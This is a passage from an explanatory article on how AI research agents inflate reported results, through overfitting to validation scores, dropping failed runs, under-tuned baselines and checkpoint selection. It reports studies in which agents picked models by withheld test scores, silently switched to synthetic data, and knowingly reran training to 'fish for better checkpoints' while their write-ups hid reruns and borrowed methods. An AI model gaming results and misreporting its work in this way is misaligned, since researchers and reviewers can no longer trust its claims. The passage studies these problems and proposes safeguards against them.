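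Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop could have come from overfitting to the old test sets or from the new ones being harder. To tell which, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If researchers had been fitting the old test sets, newer models would have had more chances to benefit, and their gains should shrink on new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. From AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the ImageNet comparison, to the highest scorer, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images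 were slightly harder.

Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest and ranks them on another part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as recounted in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

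Part of the explanation, according to Mania and colleagues, is that the models people build make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, any two were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. They calculated that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same guarantee. At the models' average accuracy, 85% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' scores, which would reduce the inflation from picking the best score by a little over a third.

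They also looked at models from automated searches, the closest thing in 2019 to a research agent. On CIFAR-10, models from one architecture search agreed on 97.5% of images. Because the models were about 97% accurate, they would have agreed on roughly 94% of images by chance, so the implied correlation is again about 0.6. A single automated search therefore gave about as much protection as a decade of work by different laboratories.

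An agent that varies one method 50 times also produces similar models, but the other conditions behind these results often do not hold. The ImageNet set that researchers tuned on has 50,000 images, and Mania and colleagues calculate that even the standard guarantee allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance before any score is likely to be wrong by more than a percentage point. With 1,000 examples, a single model's score can easily be off by that much. Kaggle hides the labels and limits how often people may submit, whereas the email agent's script prints a test score after every run.

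The ImageNet result shows that a gain of 26 points was real, but it is little evidence that a gain of one point would be. The model ranked first on the old images led the one ranked fourth by 0.4 points. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the model that had been fourth ranked first. Most gains that agents report are closer to 0.4 points than to 26.

### What agents do with validation scores

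In the most direct test so far, Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, for up to several hundred iterations each. The agents saw a validation score for each model but never the validation examples. To check whether gains in the validation score were real, the researchers also scored the models on a separate holdout set and hid those scores from the agents. Validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, and the researchers report no overfitting.

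The study's smallest validation sets for classification had 5,000 examples, and the largest had 50,000. By the table above, the best of 50 similar models on 5,000 examples would look about 0.7 points too good. At 80% accuracy, scores on two sets of that size differ by about 0.8 points by chance, so 0.7 points of inflation would be hard to detect. The study is good evidence that agents with large validation sets don't overfit badly, but that evidence doesn't extend to an agent with 500 examples.

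Bertran and colleagues also asked why the agents did so well. They had a second agent compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 points in the search. A prompt that short can't hold much detail about particular validation examples. But a "match" meant a score no more than 5% worse in relative terms, so a fresh agent could score 78% where the original scored 82% and still count as a match. The test would therefore miss a gain of one or two points from tuning.

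The same agents overfitted heavily when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents often overfitted by training on the validation examples, which is leakage in the narrow sense. This experiment shows what agents will do with full access under pressure, but it is weaker evidence about agents that see only the scores.

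*AIRA2*, a Meta study by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), found a problem at lower levels of access. The study measured agents' percentile rank, roughly the share of entries they would have beaten, in 30 past Kaggle contests. When the agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and no better after 72, at 56.3. When the system instead fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels and did all the scoring, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

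Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame this kind of stagnation on noisy evaluation rather than overfitting, the cause given in earlier work. With fixed splits, it made little difference whether they chose the final model on the data that had guided the search or on data the search had never used. An agent that makes its own splits can get a high score from an easy split or from a bug (one bug produced perfect validation scores). This is a fair account of the cause, but the effect on someone reading the agent's paper is much the same, because an agent that keeps the model with the luckiest split has still selected on noise. The study changed the splits, the hidden labels and the scoring at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

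Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that in experiments by Toledo and colleagues in 2025, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The gain suggests how tempting test scores can be. Some of it comes from finding models that really were better and the rest from luck on the test set that decided the medals, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

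Ordinary automated tuning, with no language model involved, can also choose bad settings. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025), which found that overfitting to validation scores was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

### Sealed test sets and query limits

The surest protection is to keep the test labels out of the agent's reach and score only one final model on them. The Meta system does this by evaluating models in a separate container and never passing test scores to the agents or to the program that directs the search. If the email user did the same, the agent could tune on the validation set any number of times without biasing the final test score.

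The first drawback is that holding data back leaves less for training and testing. The Meta system holds back 20% of the labelled training data to guide the search and choose the final model, and it doesn't retrain on that data afterwards. Suppose the email user has only 1,000 emails to hold out and seals half of them for the final score. The standard error of that score rises from 1.3 points to 1.8, so the score is unbiased but less precise. Comparing two models on the same emails gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but if the models agree on 90% of the emails, it still takes about 4,000 sealed emails for a true one-point gain to be twice its standard error.

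A sealed test set can also be used only once. If the agent sees a disappointing final score and resumes tuning, the set has become a validation set, and the user needs another. A user testing on customer emails may have to wait for next month's. A new test set for a public benchmark can take months to label, and it may be harder than the original, as it was for Recht and colleagues despite their care. Anyone who switches test sets therefore has to score the baseline again on the new one. A user also can't fully seal a benchmark that has been online for years, because the language model behind the agent may have seen the answers in training. Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after the model's training cutoff.

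Limiting the number of queries takes fewer resources but reduces the inflation less. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.7, cutting the number of configurations scored on the test set from 50 to 5 only halves the expected inflation, from 1.6 points to 0.8.

Limiting what each query reveals has a different drawback, because it can hide real progress from the agent. On 1,000 emails, the self-adjusting Ladder would ignore any improvement smaller than about one point, so an agent improving in steps of 0.3 points would see no progress. Bertran and colleagues tested a milder limit, telling agents only whether each model beat the best so far, by any margin. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the basic guarantee is that the first model's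 measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7. With 1,000 examples, those margins grow to 5.3 and 10.5 points. One-bit feedback is a sensible precaution on a small test set, but the guarantee is too loose to support a claim of a one-point gain.

Parallel agents can get around either kind of limit if it applies to each agent separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The Meta system runs eight workers at once and lets them share what they find. If each worker had its own Ladder, they would need about eight times as much test data for the same accuracy, unless they all submitted through one account.

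## Leaving out failed configurations

The email agent's paper leaves out the first four configurations, which did worse than the baseline, so readers don't learn that the idea failed in its first form.

An agent can also leave out a dataset on which the method lost, or a metric that got worse. It can leave out an ablation, which is a run that removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters. If removing the extra weight changes nothing, the gain came from something else, such as a better learning rate, and an agent that leaves out that ablation credits the wrong part.

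### Twelve configurations on four datasets

Suppose the agent tries 12 configurations on four datasets. This invented table gives each one's gain over the baseline in percentage points:

| Configuration | Emails | Chats | Reviews | Tickets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
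| 4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 11 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| 12 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The 48 gains average zero, with 25 positive and 23 negative, so a fair summary is "no reliable gain". If the paper reports only row 7, it can claim that the method beats the baseline on every dataset. To make the report look more thorough, an agent could keep the five rows with a positive average and say that all five variants improve on the baseline. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness, because the variants look like independent checks even though the researcher picked them from a larger set.

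Such rows can easily arise by chance. If each configuration had an independent 50% chance of a gain on each dataset, at least one of 12 configurations would show gains on all four datasets 54% of the time. If the agent may also drop one dataset, the figure rises to 99%.

Configuration 7 may still be better than the rest, but its gain of 0.6 points isn't enough to show that. With noise of this size, the best of 12 useless configurations would show a gain of almost 0.5 points on average. Training configuration 7 again with new seeds and scoring it on new data would show whether it is better.

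Tuning also means discarding poor configurations, and nobody expects a paper to list every bad learning rate. Even if the agent had picked configuration 7 on validation data, readers would need to know that it took 12 tries, since anyone who applies the method to a new problem may have to repeat the search. Dropping a dataset, however, narrows the claim, because a user can choose a learning rate but usually can't choose which emails arrive. The paper has to disclose that narrower scope.

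### Which runs an agent may exclude

Some runs should be excluded, and to identify them it helps to ask whether the agent would have dropped the run even if it had scored well. A run with a corrupted data file would be dropped either way, because the corruption makes the result invalid whatever the score.

If a run crashes because the machine loses power, the agent can repeat it with the same configuration and seed. But if it crashes because the configuration needs more memory than the machine has, the crash is a finding about the method, because other people with the same hardware will have the same problem.

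A run diverges when its loss grows without limit and the model learns nothing. Suppose two of ten runs diverge and score 12.5%, which is chance level for eight topics, while the other eight average 83.0%. An agent might call the two runs broken and report 83.0%. But the agent would have kept them if their loss had spiked and then recovered and they had scored 84%, so the exclusion fails the test. The mean of all ten, 68.9%, isn't much help either, because no run scored near it. It is more useful to report that eight of ten runs converged and that those eight averaged 83.0%.

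Agents often stop a run early because it looks poor. This saves computing time, but the run still counts towards the total, since the agent would have let it finish if it had looked good. Early scores can also mislead. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of two optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. An agent that stops runs halfway may therefore discard the configuration that would have done best, and if it stops only the baseline's runs early, it also biases the comparison.

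The hardest case is a bug that the agent looks for only after a disappointing score. Even if the bug is real and the fix is correct, an agent that never checks its good scores will leave in the bugs that raise them. Suppose bugs affect one run in five, adding two points to the score in half of those runs and subtracting two in the other half. If none are fixed, their effects cancel on average. If the agent fixes only the bugs that lower scores, its average score ends up 0.2 points too high. The remedy is to keep the fix, rerun every configuration with the corrected code, including the baseline, and inspect the best runs as closely as the worst.

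An agent can avoid most of these judgements by fixing its exclusion rules before it sees any scores. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) did this for a study in which language models labelled text. They reran each unreadable answer once with the same settings and dropped it if the second attempt also failed. They excluded a model if more than half of its answers were unreadable. Neither rule depends on which label the model chose. For training runs, a similar rule might allow one repeat after a hardware fault and count every diverged run as a failure.

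### A hundred trials against the defaults

Agents can also make a method look good by giving it 100 tuning trials and running the baseline with its default settings. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies across configurations with a standard deviation of one point. By the best-of-$k$ formula, the best of 100 configurations beats the average one by about 2.5 points. The new method therefore appears to win by about 2.5 points if the baseline's defaults are average, and still by about 1.5 if they are one point better than average.

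Unlike the gain from a lucky seed, this gain is real. The tuned model does sort new emails better, so the result would hold up with new seeds and on a sealed test set. The error is crediting the method with a gain that came from tuning. Even a complete list of runs can't correct this error, because the baseline's 99 missing trials never took place, but run counts for both methods would at least show readers that the baseline was tuned less.

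Optimizer research shows how large the effect can be. Most new optimizers are claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives thoroughly. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

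Comparing two methods at the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods.

The same thing happens in fine-tuning, a common task for research agents. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training only a small set of added weights, and it has many proposed variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one variant scored 64.06% on a set of maths problems at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 52.82%. An agent that tested only that learning rate would report an 11-point gain. But across eight learning rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than those of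 most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten LoRA methods and likewise concluded that badly chosen learning rates had created a false sense of progress.

### Gains that disappeared after retuning

Researchers have found this problem repeatedly by tuning old methods as hard as new ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for language models: the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two newer ones, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had designed. They rebuilt all three with similar components and used an automatic tuner, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is hesitating between, so lower is better. These are the results on a standard news corpus for models with 24 to 28 million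 parameters:

| Design | Published perplexity | After retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

NAS led the LSTM by 5.0 in the published results, but the LSTM led by 1.4 after retuning. Melis and colleagues think the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively, and they call such tuning almost unavoidable when developing a new model.

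The reversal is weaker than it looks in the table, though. Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one, and 58.3 is the best of the three LSTM results. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, a gap of 0.2, when they consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. So retuning erased NAS's lead on this corpus but didn't clearly put the LSTM ahead. On a second corpus, the one-layer LSTM was clearly better, scoring 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS.

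*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several kinds of GANs, which learn to generate images by training two networks against each other. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version.

Sometimes nobody looks for the fault in a weak baseline, because its low score makes the methods compared against it look better. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) studied methods that teach a network to place similar images close together. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of a method from 2006. The low scores reported for that method seem to come partly from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, and later papers kept citing those scores. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method 50 rounds of tuning and ten final runs.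 On bird photos, the 2006 method scored 68.1% and the best 2019 method scored 67.7%. Newer methods kept some of their advantage on other data, including a lead of almost four points for a 2018 method on photos of cars.

### Performance by tuning budget

Since a method's score depends on how much tuning it gets, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score as a function of the tuning budget. A researcher tries randomly chosen configurations and records every validation score. For each budget $n$, the expected score of the best of $n$ configurations is then

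$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right),$$

where $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of recorded scores at or below $v$. The reasoning is the same as for the best of $k$ seeds, but the recorded scores replace the bell curve.

Suppose five configurations score 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84%. With a budget of one, the expected score is their mean, 82.0%. With a budget of two, the chance that the better one scores 84% is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%. Doing the same calculation for the other scores gives an expected best score of 82.8%. With a budget of five, the formula gives 83.6% rather than the actual best of 84%, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. In reply, *Expected Validation Performance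 and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) found that biased estimators led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

The budget can change which model scores higher. In one of the 2019 experiments, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, simple logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than ten trials, but a lower one with more. After 50 trials each, the neural network's best validation score was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%. Measuring the budget in time instead of trials would help logistic regression further, because one neural network trial took as long as 25 logistic regression trials.

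The curves can also reveal unequal tuning in papers that don't mention it. For a paper that compared a new model with three others, Dodge and colleagues calculated how many random trials each model would need to reach its published score. The simplest baseline needed two and the new model needed 20. These estimates are rough because they depend on the range of settings that Dodge and colleagues searched, and they suspect that the original researchers tuned by hand. But readers seldom have better evidence of how much each model was tuned. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

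An agent can't apply the formula to its own 40 runs, because the formula assumes random, independent configurations and an agent chooses each one after seeing the last. It would have to finish developing the method and then run a separate random search, with the same number of trials for the method and the baseline. Even that may not be entirely fair, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, because people have learned from years of use which settings suit a popular baseline. The budgets don't need to be equal if the baseline got more tuning than the new method and still lost, because extra tuning can't explain that result.

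### Registering runs in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments on AI agents would also suit agents that train models. Researchers using it must specify the exact models, settings, outcome measures and exclusion rules, list every variant they will test, and report them all, including those that fail. For the email project, such a plan would have listed the datasets and the tuning budget for each method, making a missing dataset or an untuned baseline obvious.

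Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because nothing else discourages a long search. More seriously, an agent can finish 40 runs in an afternoon and then register the best one as its plan. Her template therefore includes a question about how many versions the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers can lie about that, though an agent's log makes a lie easier to catch.

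To address early peeking, Thomas and colleagues have researchers settle their procedure on current language models, register it, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. To test the idea, they tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies, using two labelling tasks with no true effect. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the false effect did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

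The second task asked which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. In the paper's results, about a quarter of all usable combinations produced a false effect on that task, and combinations that had produced one with one model did so with the next 27% of the time. Picking a combination because it had worked therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model. The remaining false effects are due in large part to a lenient threshold, since the study counted 53 diaries out of 100 as an effect, while conventional significance would need 59.

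An agent that develops a fine-tuning method could follow the same protocol with the next open model, provided it also retuned the baseline. A failure would show that the claim doesn't generalise, but not that the original gain came from selection. To check that the protocol preserves real effects, Thomas and colleagues chose diaries in which the second day really was lower in calories. Any competent model could find that effect because it was in the data. A training method, however, can help one model and not the next, just as the faster optimizers lost much of their lead on larger models.

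The main objection to all such plans is that nobody can plan a discovery. The email agent thought of delaying the extra weight only after its first 20 runs had failed, so no earlier plan could have included it. Vaccaro accepts that surprises matter, and asks only that researchers label exploration and confirm what they find in a separate registered study. She also allows staged plans, with rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, lengthen the context". The email agent could have treated its first 40 runs as exploration, then registered one configuration and trained it and an equally tuned baseline on ten new seeds each. This would have added 20 training runs to the original 40, plus any needed to tune the baseline.

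Fa and Culjak would leave exploration unrestricted and set requirements for the finished claim. They argue that a result produced with an agent's help is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it, and that reviewers should use their own agents to try to break it. This suits work that nobody could have planned, and it takes little effort when agents do the checking. But an agent can also select among refutation attempts, by running 20 checks and reporting only the six that its method survived. Selecting among the reviewers' checks is harder, because the agent that wrote the paper doesn't choose them.

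## What research agents have been observed to select and report

The email agent is invented, so it can show how a selected result arises but not whether real agents produce one. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in working systems in two ways. Some change a single input to the step where a system picks its best experiment, then check whether the pick changes. Others let an agent work for days with thousands of dollars of computing, then review what it did.

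### Swapping the test scores

Luo and colleagues ran the best-controlled tests, using Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from prompt to paper without human help. They invented a task so that it would not be in any language model's training data. The systems have to train a classifier to predict whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. Each rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", and a row passes only if it meets all of them.

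Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both try several candidate experiments and then choose one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues use the term "reward function" for the component that makes this choice. In Agent Laboratory, it scores each finished candidate between 0 and 1, and the system selects the one with the highest score. In The AI Scientist v2, it compares all the candidates together and picks one. The task prompt instructed both systems to tune on the validation set and described the test labels as withheld. But when the reward function chooses, it usually has access to each candidate's test score, along with the plan, the code and the other results.

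Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores affect which candidate the reward function chooses. They picked five candidates from a project so that the training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order, and recorded which one the reward function chose. Then they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. If the five candidates had scored 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82% on both validation and test, the first would now have 90% on validation and 82% on test, and the last would have 82% on validation and 90% on test. A system that chooses by training and validation scores should pick the same candidate both times.

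The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each candidate won:

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

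The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate when its test score was also the lowest, but chose it about half the time when its test score was the highest. These picks look roughly like those of a system that goes by test score 60% of the time and by the other scores 40%. Such a system would pick the top candidate 33% of the time and the bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory's picks don't fit any such mixture. Its top candidate was chosen much less often, but many of those lost picks went to the second and fourth candidates rather than the last. It may be weighing all the scores together, which would favour candidates that do fairly well on each.

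The AI Scientist v2 preferred a candidate with 82% on validation and 90% on test to one with 90% on validation and 82% on test. A careful researcher might hesitate to report the second candidate because the gap could come from a bug, but the first has an equally odd gap, so caution about bugs would count against both.

The p-values that Luo and colleagues report, below $10^{-10}$ for Agent Laboratory and below $10^{-30}$ for The AI Scientist v2, are too small. The 200 trials in each condition came from 20 projects with ten repeats each, and repeats on the same project are not independent. In the worst case, all ten repeats of a project would give the same pick, leaving only 20 independent observations per condition. The test statistic would then shrink tenfold, from 62 to 6.2 for Agent Laboratory and from 180 to 18 for The AI Scientist v2, giving p-values of about 0.18 and 0.001. The correct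 p-values probably lie well between the published and worst-case figures, partly because the same projects appear in both conditions. The effect in The AI Scientist v2 remains significant even in the worst case. The effect in Agent Laboratory is probably real, but less certain than its published p-value implies.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much the reported scores are inflated. Luo and colleagues deliberately made the validation and test scores contradict each other, whereas in an ordinary project they mostly agree, and choosing by either gives the same winner. They tend to disagree when the candidates are close, which is also when chance determines the ranking. With this task's 10,000 test examples, the highest-scoring of five equally accurate candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would score about 0.5 points too high if the candidates' scores were independent, and about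 0.25 points too high if their correlation were 0.7. On the same paper's 500-question mathematics benchmark, the figures would be 2.1 and 1.1 points.

The models behind both systems are old. Luo and colleagues used the default settings, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote code for The AI Scientist v2, with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic deprecated the Claude model in August 2025. A newer model might give the test scores less weight. But each system also has a scaffold, the program around the model that controls what information the model receives and when. If a scaffold passes test scores to the reward function, it will still do so after the model is upgraded.

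### Datasets, metrics and benchmarks

Luo and colleagues ran three other tests, with milder results. In the test with randomly flipped labels, they found no sign that either system had trained on test data. This doesn't contradict the swap experiment, because a system can keep test examples out of training and still use the test scores afterwards to decide which model to report.

In five of 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the ceiling that the flipped labels should have imposed. In three of those, it reported 100% against a ceiling of 80% or 70%. The logs and code showed that in these runs it had used part of the supplied data or generated its own. A freshly generated dataset has no flipped labels, so a classifier can reach 100% on it. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. It scored 71.0% on a subset of the data in one and 66.0% on synthetic data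 in the other, against a ceiling of 70% in both.

Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the change of data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it. Whether this is selective reporting depends on why the systems switched. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping, which is unrelated to results. Luo and colleagues suspect that the switch came from the systems' internal feedback, which seems to favour quick solutions that score well. If a system tried both datasets and kept the synthetic one because its score was higher, it selected on results. If it never tried the full dataset, it had no results to select from, but omitting the change still misleads the reader.

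The metrics test gave systems a more obvious reason to report selectively. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then flipped 30% of the test labels on either the rows with all four shapes or the rows with all four colours, which lowers one metric more than the other. With the colour rows corrupted, a simple baseline scored 66.6% on the shape metric and 61.6% on the colour metric, so a system could look better by reporting only the shape metric.

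Each system did 40 runs, ten for each combination of spoiled labels and metric order in the prompt. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse than the colour metric. According to its logs, it had settled on the shape metric while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape metric, and all three were among the ten runs in which that metric looked better. This is the only hint of selection in the data, but the difference between three of ten runs and none of ten is weak evidence (p = 0.21, Fisher's exact test).

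The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In two it reported only the shape metric, which had the lower score both times. In the remaining 16 it reported F1, training loss or a measure of its own instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Still, a system that is allowed to invent its own metric has more ways to find a good score, and a reader can't compare that score with a baseline measured on another metric.

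For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, disguised them with random five-letter names and asked each system to choose four. Each dataset had a best known score, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, even though Luo and colleagues shuffled the list every time. When the prompt included the best known scores, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without them.

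The preference for easy datasets is an unusual bias, because a high best known score suggests that the new method will score highly too but leaves less room to beat the old one. The systems also chose datasets before running anything, so they could not have been dropping those on which their own method had lost. Taking the first four datasets on a list is a poor way to choose benchmarks, but over many papers it should raise and lower results about equally often, whereas selecting on results raises them every time.

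### Fishing for better checkpoints

Evidence on newer models comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. The agent has to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the further training that a language model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

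Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cut off their internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

When progress stalled, both models began repeating nearly identical training runs. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results and did it anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and one run can produce many.

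The run count is a poor guide to how much luck went into a score if the agent also selected among checkpoints within each run. Suppose an agent repeats a useless method five times and saves ten equally good checkpoints from each run. If it scored only the last checkpoint of each run, the best of the five would lie 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average. If it scored all 50 and their scores were independent, the best would lie 2.25 above. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real figure falls between the two. Even if the agent accurately disclosed "five runs", a reader who corrected for five would correct too little.

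Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all, so its result meets all three conditions for selective reporting. Fable 5's disclosure was partial, since a reader would learn that some reruns took place but not how much they had raised the scores.

Epoch excluded the gains from reruns as outside the scope of the task. That left Fable 5 with no improvement and Sol with a small one, which Sol seems to have obtained by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method also made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores at similar training times, the in-scope part achieved only 15%. The time adjustment corrects for unequal computing rather than luck. A slow method that runs for as many steps as its rival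 uses more computing, much as a new method with 100 tuning trials uses more than a baseline with its defaults.

The write-ups were misleading about more than the reruns. Both described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. The models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on existing work, which the write-ups barely acknowledged. Owen and Bye write that the texts "weren't directly untrue", which would also describe the email agent's two-row table.

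Epoch later tried models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its description of the method never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for the term. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. It then presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main novelty. An ablation in the write-up would have shown readers that the change mattered little.

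Owen and Bye leave open whether the reruns reflect intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour, though the reason makes no difference to a reader of the write-up. The quotation from Fable 5 makes confusion about the purpose of the reruns hard to believe, at least for that model. It is weaker evidence of why the write-up played them down, because a model may make a sensible remark mid-project and fail to act on it days of computing later.

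An agent that knows about noise doesn't necessarily exploit it. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, agents in 42 of about 100 attempts discovered on their own that losses vary slightly even on the same seed, and several models redesigned how they screened recipes to make use of this. Only the average over eight fixed seeds counted, so an agent had much less to gain from picking out lucky runs and more to gain from measuring well. The comparison is loose because the tasks and many of the models differed, but it suggests that the rules for accepting a result affect how agents use their knowledge of noise.

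### Two projects with nothing hidden

The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* seem to suggest the opposite. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

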